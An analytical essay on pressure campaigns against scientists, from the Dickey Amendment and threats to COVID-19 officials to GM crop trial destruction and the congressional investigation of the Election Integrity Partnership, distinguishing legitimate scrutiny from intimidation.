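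Critics can get a researcher removed faster by alleging bias than by alleging misconduct, because they don't have to prove that the work is wrong. In 2007 Deborah Rice, a toxicologist for the state of Maine, chaired an EPA panel on a flame retardant called deca. The American Chemistry Council, a trade group, complained that Rice could not be impartial because she had urged Maine's legislature to phase the chemical out. That was a reasonable point to raise. The EPA then dropped Rice from the panel and deleted her name and comments from the finished review, citing "the perception of a potential conflict of interest". Needleman, a friend of Rice's, objected that the agency had not examined the charge. John Dingell, a Democratic congressman who was investigating the agency's panels, pointed out that the EPA routinely used reviewers from the chemical industry.

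### The back pain guidelines

The spine surgeons who fought federal back pain guidelines in 1995 targeted an agency rather than an individual scientist. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research had both funded the underlying studies and issued the guidelines, so its opponents could stop both kinds of work by cutting one line of the federal budget. The surgeons had a professional stake in the advice. *Chiropractic and CAM Utilization* notes that the 1994 guidelines recommended spinal manipulation, among other non-surgical treatments. Chiropractors offer spinal manipulation, and surgeons generally do not.

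The surgeons were probably not the only cause of the budget cut that followed. A new Republican majority was looking for agencies to close, and many of its members associated this one with President Clinton's failed health reform. The money came back within a few years, and in 1999 Congress took the word "policy" out of the agency's name. But the agency did not go back to writing guidelines like those of 1994. It paid outside centres to review the evidence and left the recommendations to others.

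### The Dickey Amendment

Firearm researchers waited much longer for their money. In 1993 a study funded by the CDC found that people who kept guns at home were more likely to be murdered there. The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused the agency of using public money to campaign for gun control, and could point to a CDC official who had compared guns to cigarettes. In 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a sentence to the federal spending bill, with the NRA's support, barring the use of CDC injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control".

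The sentence did not forbid research, but Congress also took $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, exactly the amount the agency had been spending on firearm injuries. Officials unsure how to read the vague wording could take the cut as a hint. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* describes a chilling effect that almost ended federal funding of such work. By 2011, Congress had extended similar language to the NIH.

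The Justice Department's research arm kept paying for studies of gun violence, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. Criminal justice researchers mostly study deterrence and investigations, while public health researchers study prevention, including the role of poverty and surroundings. So the amendment affected which questions the government paid to answer, as well as how much it spent.

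Recovery took about a quarter of a century. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Obama told the agencies that the amendment did not ban research, and the NIH funded a few studies. Large sums arrived only after Congress agreed that the amendment allowed research. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* reports that the CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million between 2020 and 2022. It also reports that the funding gap had left the field's records so scattered that they could support only narrow studies.

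*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* counted publications and found that output began to fall in the late 1990s or early 2000s and kept falling for about a decade. The timing fits the amendment, but gun murders had also dropped sharply since 1993, which may have made the subject seem less urgent. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* questions whether new money will produce more firearm researchers without mentors to train them. Dickey changed his mind, and in 2012 he and the former head of the CDC's injury centre jointly called for more research.

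### Threats to COVID-19 experts

In the 1990s an attack on a health agency took lobbyists, lawyers and friendly members of Congress, but during the pandemic people often needed only a health official's home address to mount one. In May 2020 a speaker at a public meeting in Orange County, California, read out the address of the county's health officer, Nichole Quick, who had ordered people to wear masks. Protesters went to her house and she received a death threat. Quick resigned in June, and within days the county dropped the order.

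The most dangerous case was that of Marc Van Ranst, a virologist who had become one of Belgium's best-known advocates of pandemic restrictions. On May 17, 2021, Jürgen Conings, a soldier with far-right views who had threatened Van Ranst before, took weapons from an army barracks and disappeared. Investigators established that he had waited near Van Ranst's home that day. Police found his car the next day with four anti-tank rocket launchers inside. Van Ranst and his family spent weeks in a safe house until searchers found Conings dead in June, apparently by suicide. Belgium's security services had put Conings on a list of potentially violent extremists, yet he could still draw weapons from the armoury. Tens of thousands of people joined a Facebook group supporting him before the company removed it.

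American politicians helped direct this kind of anger at scientists, though they rarely called for violence. In January 2022 Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, told the Senate that he had received death threats and his family had received obscene calls because of false accusations by Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky. Fauci held up a page from Paul's website with a request for donations beside the words "Fire Dr. Fauci". Paul objected to the idea that people who questioned Fauci were responsible for threats. Paul gained attention and money from the accusations whether or not anyone acted on them. Later that year a federal judge sentenced a West Virginia man to 37 months in prison for emailing threats to Fauci and other officials.

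Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher in Houston, went through a faster version of this in June 2023. After Joe Rogan, one of the world's most popular podcasters, interviewed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a presidential candidate and longtime critic of vaccines, Hotez shared an article that criticised the episode. Rogan offered to give $100,000 to charity if Hotez would debate Kennedy on the show. Other wealthy men added to the sum, and Elon Musk told his followers that Hotez was afraid to debate. Kennedy said he wanted a respectful discussion. Hotez declined the debate but offered to talk to Rogan. He said two people then confronted him outside his home and taunted him to debate Kennedy.

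An invitation to debate is not harassment, and nobody has shown that Rogan, Musk or Kennedy wanted anyone to visit Hotez's house. Philip Morris had to pay intermediaries to spread its complaints about Stanton Glantz, but in 2023 each participant had his own reasons to join in, and the audience could reach Hotez directly.

### The attack on the CDC

On August 8, 2025, CDC security guards in Atlanta stopped Patrick Joseph White, 30, who then drove to a pharmacy across the street and opened fire on the agency's main campus. White killed David Rose, a DeKalb County police officer, and then himself. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2025) recovered five firearms and more than 500 shell casings. More than 180 bullets hit six campus buildings, but no CDC employees died.

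Investigators found writings at White's home that expressed discontent with the COVID-19 vaccine. The bureau's director said White wanted to make the public aware of this discontent, according to WABE's *Shooter attacked CDC headquarters to protest COVID-19 vaccines* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that he believed his vaccination had worsened his back pain. He had also talked about suicide, and someone had alerted the police several weeks earlier.

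This is strong evidence of why White chose the CDC, but it does not show who or what convinced him that the vaccine had hurt him. Many employees blamed Kennedy, who had become health secretary that year and had once called the agency a "cesspool of corruption". An open letter from current and former health staff asked Kennedy to stop spreading inaccurate information, affirm the CDC's scientific integrity and guarantee his workforce's safety, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Hundreds of HHS staff sign letter*. Signatures rose from about 600 to more than 5,400 by August 26. BMJ's *Over 5000 US government health employees denounce “dangerous and deceitful” RFK Jr* reported that many people signed anonymously because they feared for their safety or expected retaliation.

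Kennedy's department answered that linking its reforms to "a suicidal mass shooter" was an attempt to politicise a tragedy, according to NPR (2025). The head of the FBI's Atlanta office said his agents had seen no rise in threats based on misinformation about the CDC. That makes it harder to argue that the shooting was the culmination of growing threats, though one man can be dangerous even when threats are not increasing.

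Kennedy condemned the violence the day after the shooting, saying that "no one should face violence while working to protect the health of others", and he toured the campus that Monday. Staff called his response "delayed and cursory" in their letter, and Health Policy Watch's *US Health Staff Send Protest Letter to RFK and Congress* noted that in an interview shortly after the attack he had criticised the agency's handling of the pandemic. The White House sent condolences through a spokesman, according to ABC News, but a year later President Trump had made no statement of his own.

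Susan Monarez, the CDC's new director, spoke to all staff on the Tuesday after the shooting. Technical trouble cut the call short, and a union message called the 12-minute meeting "insultingly insufficient", CBS News' *After CDC shooting, leadership vacuums and delays frustrate staff* reported. The union wanted more armed guards, bulletproof glass and a better alert system. With the existing system, loudspeakers had failed in several buildings and many phones never received the emergency text. The union's local president said employees had stopped wearing their public health uniforms to work and were afraid to discuss health questions with strangers.

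In August 2026 repairs to the windows and doors were still unfinished. Kennedy returned that month to unveil a plaque and rename a street in honour of Rose and other first responders. Goodman reports in *One year after shooting, CDC workers say they still feel like targets* that many employees worked from home to avoid him. One official was still in counselling for post-traumatic stress, and a man who had worked at the CDC for more than 15 years had left because of the trauma. A spokeswoman for Kennedy said he "unequivocally condemns" the attack and remains committed to the safety of every employee.

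### Prosecutions and funding bans in 2026

CDC vaccine staff also worked for a secretary who disputed their findings. Kennedy replaced all 17 of the agency's outside vaccine advisers and ordered its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. Monarez lost the director's job within weeks of the shooting, after refusing to commit to policies she considered unscientific. In July 2026, her successor, Erica Schwartz, told a Senate committee that Kennedy would allow her to be the director. Bill Cassidy, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that a director could "just take orders" and asked whether she would stand up to political meddling.

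In 2026, virus researchers came under pressure from prosecutors, Congress and the agencies that funded them, much of it over the origin of COVID-19. Paul and other Republicans say that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan and that Fauci covered this up, which he denies. Most virologists think the virus passed from animals to people at a market, though several US intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory origin.

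The case against David Morens, a former adviser to Fauci, had the firmest basis. In April, prosecutors charged him with using personal email to hide records about coronavirus research. Chemistry World's *Arrest of Fauci’s former aide sparks political persecution concerns* reported alarm among American researchers after armed FBI agents raided the 78-year-old's home and took him to court in handcuffs. In August he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, which carries up to five years in prison. *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (Carlson and Stein, 2026) reported that his lawyer said he had taken responsibility and that an outside attorney thought the charges looked solid. As with the East Anglia emails, the critics were right that a scientist had tried to keep records from them. The plea does not show where the virus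 came from or justify how agents arrested him.

Fauci's case looks more like a pursuit. Paul, who now chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, subpoenaed him after saying repeatedly that he belonged "behind bars". On July 29 Fauci refused to answer questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID* (Popli, 2026) reported that he told the senators Paul wanted him "to say something, anything" that could support a prosecution, and had released his private pandemic diary to intimidate him. President Biden had pardoned Fauci in January 2025, but the pardon could not protect him from a perjury charge over new testimony. On August 6 the committee voted to hold him in contempt (Boggs, 2026, *Senate committee votes to hold Dr. Fauci in contempt of Congress*). The Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute.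 In late September Brandenburg (2026), in *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department*, was still urging it not to.

The health department also moved in May to cut off federal funding for Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina. It alleged a "pattern of deception" in his communications with the NIH, and Baric denied wrongdoing.

Activists, an online influencer and members of Congress all took up the case of Vincent Munster, who studied dangerous viruses at the NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana. KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* sets out the order of events:

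- On January 25 border agents in Detroit stopped Munster and a colleague, Claude Kwe, who were bringing mpox samples back from the Republic of Congo.
- In April the White Coat Waste Project, which opposes publicly funded animal testing, paid for billboards in seven cities calling to "End Fauci's Labs".
- In May the group posted about an investigation into Munster, citing an anonymous letter. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, told 1.9 million followers that "Fauci Holdovers" were about to unleash Ebola, and asked why the two men were not in prison.
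- Little more than a week later Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana asked the health department to investigate.
- On June 2 the authorities arrested both men on charges of conspiring to smuggle mpox and lying to border agents.
- In mid-July Representative Paul Gosar of Arizona cited the charges as a reason to close the laboratory.

Agents had stopped the men months before the activists' first post, so the activists did not start the investigation. Loomer and Sheehy may have pushed prosecutors to act, but the order of events doesn't prove that they did. FBI tests confirmed that the virus in the samples was inactive, and scientists told KFF Health News that any offence was about paperwork. A former CDC official remembered reprimands for such lapses but no arrests. But lying to border agents is a crime even if the samples are harmless, and an associate director of Munster's own laboratory said the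 accusations were "not trivial". Kwe's lawyer said his client was presumed innocent, and Munster's lawyer did not respond to requests for comment.

Gosar wanted to shut a whole laboratory because two of its staff had been charged, though no trial had taken place. Munster, an Ebola specialist, had been locked out of the laboratory since shortly after the airport stop, and by July one of the worst Ebola epidemics on record was spreading in Africa.

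## What happened to geneticists?

Geneticists have faced pressure from left-wing scientists, environmental activists, supporters of the biotechnology industry and a bomber who hated modern technology. Several of these opponents had serious ethical objections, so some cases are harder to judge than the tobacco industry's attack on Stanton Glantz.

### The extra Y chromosome study

Most men have one X and one Y chromosome, but about one in a thousand has an extra Y (XYY). In the 1960s, researchers tested 197 patients at a Scottish hospital for mentally ill people considered dangerous. They found eight XYY men, more than 30 times the expected number, according to the review *Neurocognitive outcomes of individuals with a sex chromosome trisomy*. A study of these patients could not show how XYY men behave in general, but journalists began to write about a "criminal chromosome". Pritchard and Goldfarb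 (2000) report in *The XYY Controversy* that lawyers in at least two 1968 cases persuaded juries that an extra Y made their clients less culpable.

A fairer test is to find XYY boys at birth and watch how they develop. By 1968, Stanley Walzer, a Harvard child psychiatrist, and the geneticist Park Gerald were testing newborn boys at the Boston Hospital for Women and twice a year visiting the families of those with an extra chromosome. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ending the Test for Extra Chromosomes*, they found more than 80 such boys, nearly half of them XYY. The Justice Department and the crime centre of the National Institute of Mental Health had granted the project more than $465,000 over eight years.

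In late 1973 members of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, heard about the study. The best-known critics were the molecular biologists Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT. Their strongest objection was about consent. At first, parents could learn of the test only from a hospital brochure. If a boy tested positive, an investigator told the parents that he had a rare chromosomal condition and asked them to join the study. Parents who had just heard this were in a poor position to refuse, and the form they signed did not explain everything the researchers were looking for. Walzer later began asking mothers for written consent before the blood test. Beckwith credited the critics for this change, while Gerald credited stricter rules.

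The other problem, which better forms could not solve, was that parents who believe their son has a criminal chromosome may treat him with suspicion, and he may behave worse because of it. Walzer had conceded in a grant application that such a fear could be "detrimental to the child's development". The fear could also spoil the results, because nobody could separate the effect of the chromosome from the effect of worried parents. But if the researchers told parents less, they would be deceiving them.

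The critics also objected on political grounds, because they thought research on genes and crime blamed poor people's biology for problems society had caused. Beckwith said the study had "no potential good", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard MIT Scientists Blast Boston Study* (1974).

The critics mostly used official procedures. Their own account, Science for the People's *The XYY Controversy (Continued)* (1975), says they considered handing out leaflets at the hospital but decided this would harass pregnant women. Instead, they complained to Harvard Medical School in May 1974, and went to the newspapers in November, when they no longer expected the school to act. Two Harvard committees approved the study. Science for the People alleged that the first committee's chairman had hidden a majority vote that the risks outweighed the benefits, and that the second committee never heard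 the critics. In March 1975 the medical faculty voted 199 to 35 against reopening the matter.

Both sides reported intimidation. Walzer said he had received threatening phone calls and had lost a year of research to the dispute. The critics said they did not know who had made the calls. Gerald said colleagues were now avoiding controversial research. On the other side, junior faculty told the critics they could not support them in an open vote for fear of losing their jobs.

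Walzer stopped testing newborns on May 1, less than two months after winning the faculty vote, but kept following the boys he had already found. He said it was "just wrong" to conclude that he stopped because he was worn down. Gerald believed the pressure had influenced Walzer, and Science for the People claimed the result as a victory. Two advocacy groups, the Children's Defense Fund and the Massachusetts Advocacy Center, had also threatened to sue over consent. Gerald's explanation seems most likely, since the vote could not protect Walzer from a lawsuit or more months of argument.

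Later research supported part of each side's case. In a Danish study, five of 12 XYY men (42%) had criminal convictions, compared with 9% of men with the usual chromosomes. Their crimes were mostly against property, and lower intelligence explained part of the difference. Another study followed boys identified at birth in Edinburgh and found that the odds of antisocial behaviour in adulthood were about five times as high for those with XYY. The critics were right that the violent XYY man was a myth, but the Edinburgh researchers did find a real difference in behaviour, using the kind of study that Beckwith had called useless. In a Harvard Medical School memorial, a former colleague credited Walzer's work with the boys with improving the care of such children.

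The critics wanted to stop the study, not just improve it. Their campaign was still mostly scrutiny, because they argued about the study's ethics and design, and their complaint about consent was sound. The threatening calls were intimidation, regardless of who made them.

### Kaczynski's bomb and letters

On June 22, 1993, Charles Epstein, a geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, opened a padded envelope at home and it exploded. He lost several fingers and suffered a broken arm and abdominal injuries. Epstein was known for his research on Down's syndrome. Los Angeles Times' *UC Geneticist Badly Hurt in Letter Bomb Attack* reported that an FBI spokesman at first thought the attack was probably unrelated to this "somewhat benign" work. He pointed out that Epstein used mice, whereas animal rights extremists were usually angrier about experiments on primates.

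The sender was Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician and the "Unabomber" from the Heartland Institute's billboard. He had been attacking scientists, businesspeople and others since 1978, and two days later another of his bombs badly injured David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale.

On April 20, 1995, Kaczynski mailed letters to Phillip Sharp of MIT and Richard Roberts of New England Biolabs, who had shared a Nobel Prize for their work on genes. He warned them to stop their research. Four days later, one of his bombs killed a timber industry lobbyist in California. *Scientists on edge after Unabomber letters* (Saltus, 1995) reported that many Boston researchers refused to discuss the danger in public after news of the letters came out. One geneticist asked not to be named because "who knows who reads what".

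Kaczynski published a long manifesto against technology, but in his private journals he gave a different motive. "I emphasize that my motivation is personal revenge," he wrote in an entry that prosecutors released before his sentencing in 1998. He told the court that prosecutors were trying to discredit his ideas by discrediting him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Unabomber Gets 4 Life Sentences*. Whatever his motive, he used the letters to Sharp and Roberts to try to frighten them into stopping their research, and other geneticists became afraid to speak.

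### Ignacio Chapela and the Mexican maize

The fight over genetically modified (GM) crops produced campaigns from both sides. In November 2001 Ignacio Chapela and his student David Quist, of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that they had found DNA from GM crops in traditional maize in Oaxaca, Mexico. Farmers first domesticated maize in Mexico, and the government had stopped approving the planting of GM maize there in 1998. If Chapela and Quist were right, modified genes had spread where they were not supposed to be. More surprisingly, they also claimed that the foreign DNA had broken up and scattered through the maize genome.

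Attacks on the paper appeared almost at once on AgBioWorld, an email list popular with supporters of biotechnology. Someone posting as "Mary Murphy" wrote that Chapela was an activist and therefore biased, and someone posting as "Andura Smetacek" accused him of working with environmental groups. Scientists on the list took up the complaints, and some pressed *Nature* to retract the paper.

In 2002 the campaigner Jonathan Matthews and the journalist George Monbiot reported that neither woman seemed to exist. They traced Murphy's messages to the Bivings Group, a public relations firm that worked for Monsanto, the leading maker of GM seeds, and some of Smetacek's to a Monsanto computer. Bivings denied running a campaign against Chapela. According to Monbiot, a Bivings spokesman then told the BBC that one email had come from someone who worked for the firm or used its services, but Bivings disputed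 this. The technical evidence links the messages to the two companies' computers but does not show who wrote them or whether anyone at Monsanto ordered them.

The paper also had critics who used their own names. In two letters published in *Nature* in April 2002, they argued that Quist and Chapela's method was prone to false results, especially for the claim about scattered DNA. The two men admitted some errors and offered new tests in support of their main finding. The journal's editor wrote that the evidence was not sufficient to justify publishing the paper, but did not formally retract it. A later survey, published in 2005, found no modified DNA in maize samples from Oaxaca, but another from 2009 found some.

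Some of the scientific critics had links to a Berkeley department that had accepted $25 million from the biotechnology company Novartis, a deal that Chapela had opposed. Berkeley refused him tenure in 2003 and granted it in 2005. Chapela said he was refused because he had opposed the deal, while university officials said the process was fair.

The published letters were scrutiny, even if some of the writers had reasons to dislike Chapela. The invented names, by contrast, made accusations about his character look like the views of independent members of the public, much as the "130/10 Club" had done for the attack on Glantz's grant.

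### Kevin Folta's emails

Kevin Folta, a plant scientist at the University of Florida, spoke and wrote in favour of GM crops, which most scientists consider as safe to eat as other crops. In February 2015 US Right to Know, a group that opposes the GM industry and received much of its early money from the Organic Consumers Association, began sending public universities records requests for the emails of academics who defended the technology. The University of Florida released more than 4,000 pages of Folta's emails.

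The emails showed that Monsanto had given $25,000 in 2014 to Folta's outreach programme, which taught scientists and others how to talk to the public about biotechnology. Folta had not disclosed the donation and had publicly denied having ties to the company. In one message he promised Monsanto "a solid return on the investment". Folta said that the money had gone to the university and paid for travel and workshops, not for his research or salary, and that it had not changed what he said about the science.

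Folta reported being threatened. The university gave the money to a campus food pantry. *The New York Times* had put the emails on its front page, and Folta later sued the newspaper for defamation. A federal judge ruled for the newspaper in 2019.

Opponents attacked both Chapela and Folta over their allies. Chapela's opponents used invented names, while US Right to Know, which investigated Folta, acted openly and found a real donation. Audiences who heard Folta speak about Monsanto's products had good reason to want to know about the money, but this doesn't settle when a group is justified in demanding a scientist's emails. The donation did not make Folta's scientific claims false or excuse the threats.

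### The Rothamsted wheat trial

Other opponents of GM crops targeted the plants. Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute north of London, had engineered wheat to give off a scent that aphids release when something attacks them. The scent makes other aphids flee and attracts wasps that attack aphids. In the laboratory it repelled three species of aphid, so the researchers hoped farmers could use less insecticide.

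The British government approved outdoor trials of the wheat for 2012 and 2013. Defra, the environment ministry, said the government's expert committee was satisfied that the trials would not harm health or the environment. Defra attached conditions to keep the wheat out of food. Rothamsted planted it in eight plots, each six metres square.

A group called Take the Flour Back announced that its supporters would "decontaminate" the site on May 27, 2012, meaning they would pull up the wheat. A month before that date, the scientists replied with an open letter, reproduced in Science Media Centre NZ's *UK scientists call on anti-GM group to reconsider threats*. They wrote that they could not stop the protesters, did not want anyone to use force against them, and would be glad to meet them.

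In their letter, the scientists addressed the protesters as fellow environmentalists. The group had said it doubted that the wheat would even repel aphids. The scientists answered, "You could be right," but said that if the protesters destroyed the trial, nobody would ever know. They had promised not to patent the results, and they argued that attacks on public research would leave the field to big companies, which could afford guards. The scientists made the same appeal in a YouTube video, and a petition supporting them collected more than 6,000 signatures in just over two weeks.

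Take the Flour Back replied on May 2, in a letter that GMWatch's *Open letter to Rothamsted* (2012) reposted. The group accepted a debate on neutral ground but refused to call off the action. It made several objections:

- Pollen or seed could reach other farms, and farmers in North America had lost export sales after such contamination.
- Nobody had tested the long-term effects of eating the wheat.
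- The plants carried a gene for antibiotic resistance.
- Only a large agrochemical company would be able to sell the wheat, whatever the scientists had promised about patents.

More than 350 bakers, millers, farmers and consumers had already pledged not to use GM wheat. The fear about exports was reasonable, because customers can reject a crop even if it is safe. The group had less reason to object that nobody had tested the wheat as food, since the government's conditions were meant to keep it from being eaten. The two sides also argued about whether the wheat contained a "cow gene". The scientists called this a misunderstanding, while the protesters pointed out that Rothamsted had described one gene as most similar to a cow's in its own application. Both had a point, since the scientists had made the gene chemically, but the enzyme it produced resembled a cow's.

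The public debate never took place. Rothamsted booked a venue in London, but the group did not take part. A farmer who opposed the trial did debate John Pickett, who led the research, on BBC television.

Campaigners complained that Rothamsted's appeal was a public relations operation. GMWatch pointed out that Sense About Science, which it called a lobby group, had launched the video and the petition. It also objected that the head of the farmers' union had compared the planned destruction to Nazi book-burning, in a speech the union sent to the press in advance. That comparison was as crude as Heartland's billboard. The scientists did have professional help, but unlike "Mary Murphy", they signed the letter with their own names and appeared in the video themselves.

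Despite the appeal, Hector Christie climbed the fence a week before the protest and damaged part of the crop. He later admitted criminal damage, and a court fined him £350 and ordered him to pay Rothamsted £3,850 in compensation, according to *Man fined for GM food trial attack* (Sword, 2012). The local council, with the home secretary's approval, banned protesters from gathering on the institute's land. On May 27 as many as 500 police officers guarded the site, according to Farmers Weekly's *GM wheat field trial fails to deter aphids*. British Baker reported that police counted about 200 protesters and the organisers more than 400. Police stopped the march and arrested two men for trespassing, and the wheat survived. Rothamsted also suffered a cyberattack that year, according to DW's *UK GM trial*.

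The security cost far more than the science. Toby Bruce, the lead author of the study, gave the figures in Farmers Weekly's *9 questions about the GM wheat trial answered*:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Research | £732,000 |
| Fencing | £444,000 |
| Additional security | £1,794,439 |

The fence and other security together cost about three times as much as the research, but they also protected other trials at Rothamsted.

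Bruce, Aradottir and colleagues (2015) reported in *The first crop plant genetically engineered to release an insect pheromone* that the modified wheat had as many aphids in the field as ordinary wheat. Cold, wet summers had kept aphid numbers low, which made an effect harder to detect. The scientists also suspected a problem with how the wheat released the scent, because it did so constantly, whereas an aphid under attack gives off a short burst. Aphids raised on the wheat in the laboratory had responded much less to the scent.

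The Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, called the trial "a waste of time and money whether it worked or not". It argued that aphids are not a serious problem for British wheat, and put the total cost at £2.97 million, as quoted in the University of Bath's *E-beta-farnesene is best in short bursts* (2015). A public funder can fairly ask whether the problem was worth studying. But about three-quarters of that total went on fencing and security, which Bruce said the institute had been forced to increase by repeated threats and Christie's break-in. Take the Flour Back had been right to doubt that the wheat would repel aphids in the field, but nobody could have known this if the group had pulled up the crop.

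### Trials that activists destroyed

Activists destroyed other trials. In 2007 the chemical company BASF protected its GM potatoes near Cambridge with fences and a High Court injunction against trespassers. Campaigners climbed the fences in the early hours and pulled up the crop, days after police had guarded the site during a protest, according to GMWatch's *GM protester hit with fine*. The next year, at the University of Leeds, activists destroyed 400 potato plants that Howard Atkinson had modified to resist worms. In New Zealand in 2012, attackers destroyed hundreds of GM pines belonging to Scion, a forestry research institute.

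Rothamsted had two advantages over the Cambridge site. Take the Flour Back announced the date of its action, which gave the police and the scientists weeks to prepare. The government's research funder also paid for guards around the clock, which mattered because an injunction was little use at night without someone there to enforce it.

The scientists' appeal won public support, but a French case suggests it would not have saved the wheat without the police. The agricultural research institute INRA was testing GM vines in Colmar for resistance to a virus. It had consulted local people before planting and set up a committee of residents, growers and environmentalists to follow the trial. In August 2010 about 60 activists from elsewhere in France pulled up the vines anyway.

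## What happened to researchers of online misinformation?

Researchers of online misinformation study how false or misleading claims spread on social media and how the platforms respond. Their field resembles AI safety more than any other that has faced harassment campaigns. It was young and small. Its two leading American university centres, at Stanford and the University of Washington, both opened in 2019, each with about $5 million from one main donor. Researchers needed data and goodwill from the companies they studied, and some had worked for them. Alex Stamos, who founded the Stanford centre, had been Facebook's head of security. Many Republicans came to see the field as an arm of the Democratic Party. AI safety shares most of these features, and a report published in September 2026 likened the two fields.

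### The Election Integrity Partnership

In 2020 four groups formed the Election Integrity Partnership to track rumours about that year's US election. They were the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analysis firm Graphika, and a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank. About 120 people took part, according to the University of Washington's *UW Center for an Informed Public co-authors report on mis- and disinformation* (2021). The partnership said it investigated only rumours about how elections are run, not claims about candidates or their policies.

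Renée DiResta was the observatory's research director. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta (2026) explains that analysts, most of them undergraduates, opened a file called a "ticket" for each rumour, such as a story about ballots in a dumpster. Outsiders could send tips, and the partnership invited both political parties to do so. If a post seemed to be a significant violation of a platform's rules, the analysts sometimes sent the ticket to the platform, which decided what to do.

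DiResta says the platforms did nothing roughly two-thirds of the time, mostly added labels when they did act, and took "very little" down. The partnership's final report says platforms labelled 21% of the links it sent them and removed 13%, so removals were not as rare as DiResta suggests. She says almost everything the platforms removed was a threat of violence, a phishing attempt or a fake official account.

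Critics call the same work "censorship by surrogate", a phrase the law professor Jonathan Turley used in testimony to Congress. Turley (2023) argues that federal agencies, which the First Amendment bars from suppressing lawful speech, got round that ban by using allies in universities and the media. The critics' best evidence concerns CISA, the cybersecurity agency of the Department of Homeland Security. Stanford students interning at CISA had suggested the project, and an Atlantic Council employee wrote in a July 2020 email that the partners had set it up "at the request of" the agency. Stamos told congressional investigators that the agency had a smaller role. The Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group* compared his answers with other records and accused him of playing down the agency's involvement.

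Critics also asked who decided what was false. In February 2021 a lawyer checking the partnership's draft report put that question to the Washington centre. Racket News' *FOIA Files* published the emails and concluded that the researchers had "not much of a system at all". The question was reasonable, because the researchers were reporting other people's posts in the middle of an election.

Stanford replied that the partnership never censored speech or called for anyone to censor it. The second claim is too strong, because some tickets recommended that platforms remove a post. But a recommendation is government censorship only if officials are behind it and the platform cannot safely refuse. The platforms refused most of the time. Congress still had a legitimate reason to ask questions, because the partnership had close contact with a federal agency and its members were taking part in a political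 dispute as well as studying it.

### From a blog to Congress

According to DiResta, the campaign began in late 2022 on the blog of Mike Benz, a former State Department official. Benz described the partnership as a government plot and claimed that it had got 22 million tweets censored. The number came from the researchers' own published analysis, where they counted the tweets that spread the election's most viral rumours, not the tweets that anyone had reported or removed. Benz has continued to describe the partnership as a censorship operation.

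Elon Musk had just bought Twitter (now X) and was giving journalists access to its internal documents. Some of those journalists took up Benz's theory, and Musk shared it with millions of followers. DiResta was a target of these attacks and does not claim to be neutral, but anyone can check where the 22 million figure came from.

After Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023, Jim Jordan of Ohio became chairman of the Judiciary Committee and of a new subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. The subcommittee subpoenaed Stanford, on the theory that the observatory's research was itself "the censorship of disfavored speech". Jordan also demanded records of what student volunteers had said to each other about social media posts, and Stamos testified for eight hours, according to the blog Progress Pond.

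The House Judiciary Committee's *Reports*, an official list, shows how the investigation widened. In June 2023 the committee accused CISA of colluding with technology companies and "disinformation" partners. In November it turned to the universities, with a report on "pseudo-experts and bureaucrats", and released the partnership's tickets. In February 2024 it accused the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded some of the research, of paying for automated tools "to censor online speech". Publishing the tickets helped both sides, since outsiders could now see what the analysts had sent, and DiResta cites them in her defence. Congress's need for undergraduates' conversations is less obvious.

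Private lawsuits came at the same time. On May 2, 2023, Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against vaccine mandates, sued the researchers and their institutions, accusing them of conspiring with the government to censor conservatives. America First Legal, a group founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, represented them. The suit also covered the Virality Project, in which some of the same researchers had tracked rumours about COVID-19 vaccines. Michigan Public (2024) reported that researchers at Stanford, Washington and elsewhere faced many subpoenas and document requests, online harassment and millions of dollars in legal fees.

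DiResta says a judge's mistake made the abuse worse. On July 4, 2023, in a related case, Judge Terry Doughty claimed she had said the partnership was designed to "get around" legal limits on the government. She says she never said this. Threats followed, but she felt unable to correct him in public because he was also hearing the suit against her.

### Stanford and Washington

Stanford and its university partner faced the same accusations from the same people, but only the partner kept its election team. Stamos left the Stanford Internet Observatory in November 2023. In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract and that others on the eight-person team had been looking for jobs on the university's advice. The Judiciary Committee celebrated the news, according to The Washington Times' *Big win*.

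Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory "as a result of outside pressure". It said that the founding grants would soon run out and that the work would continue under new leadership. DiResta says Stanford shut the observatory down because of the combined lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. Both explanations could be true, because a centre that costs its university millions in legal fees will struggle to attract new donors. But Stanford has not published records showing how it made the decision.

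The Center for an Informed Public continued its work outside the partnership, which announced that it would not cover the 2024 election or any later one. The Center published its own quick analyses of election rumours on its website and in a newsletter. InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks* reports that, in one case, the Center's researchers followed a claim that hundreds of illegal voters had registered at a single Washington state address, which belonged to a homeless services organisation.

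| | Stanford Internet Observatory | Center for an Informed Public |
|---|---|---|
| University | Private | Public |
| Size in 2024 | 8 people | About 20 researchers on election rumours |
| Day-to-day leaders | Staff without tenure | Tenured professors |
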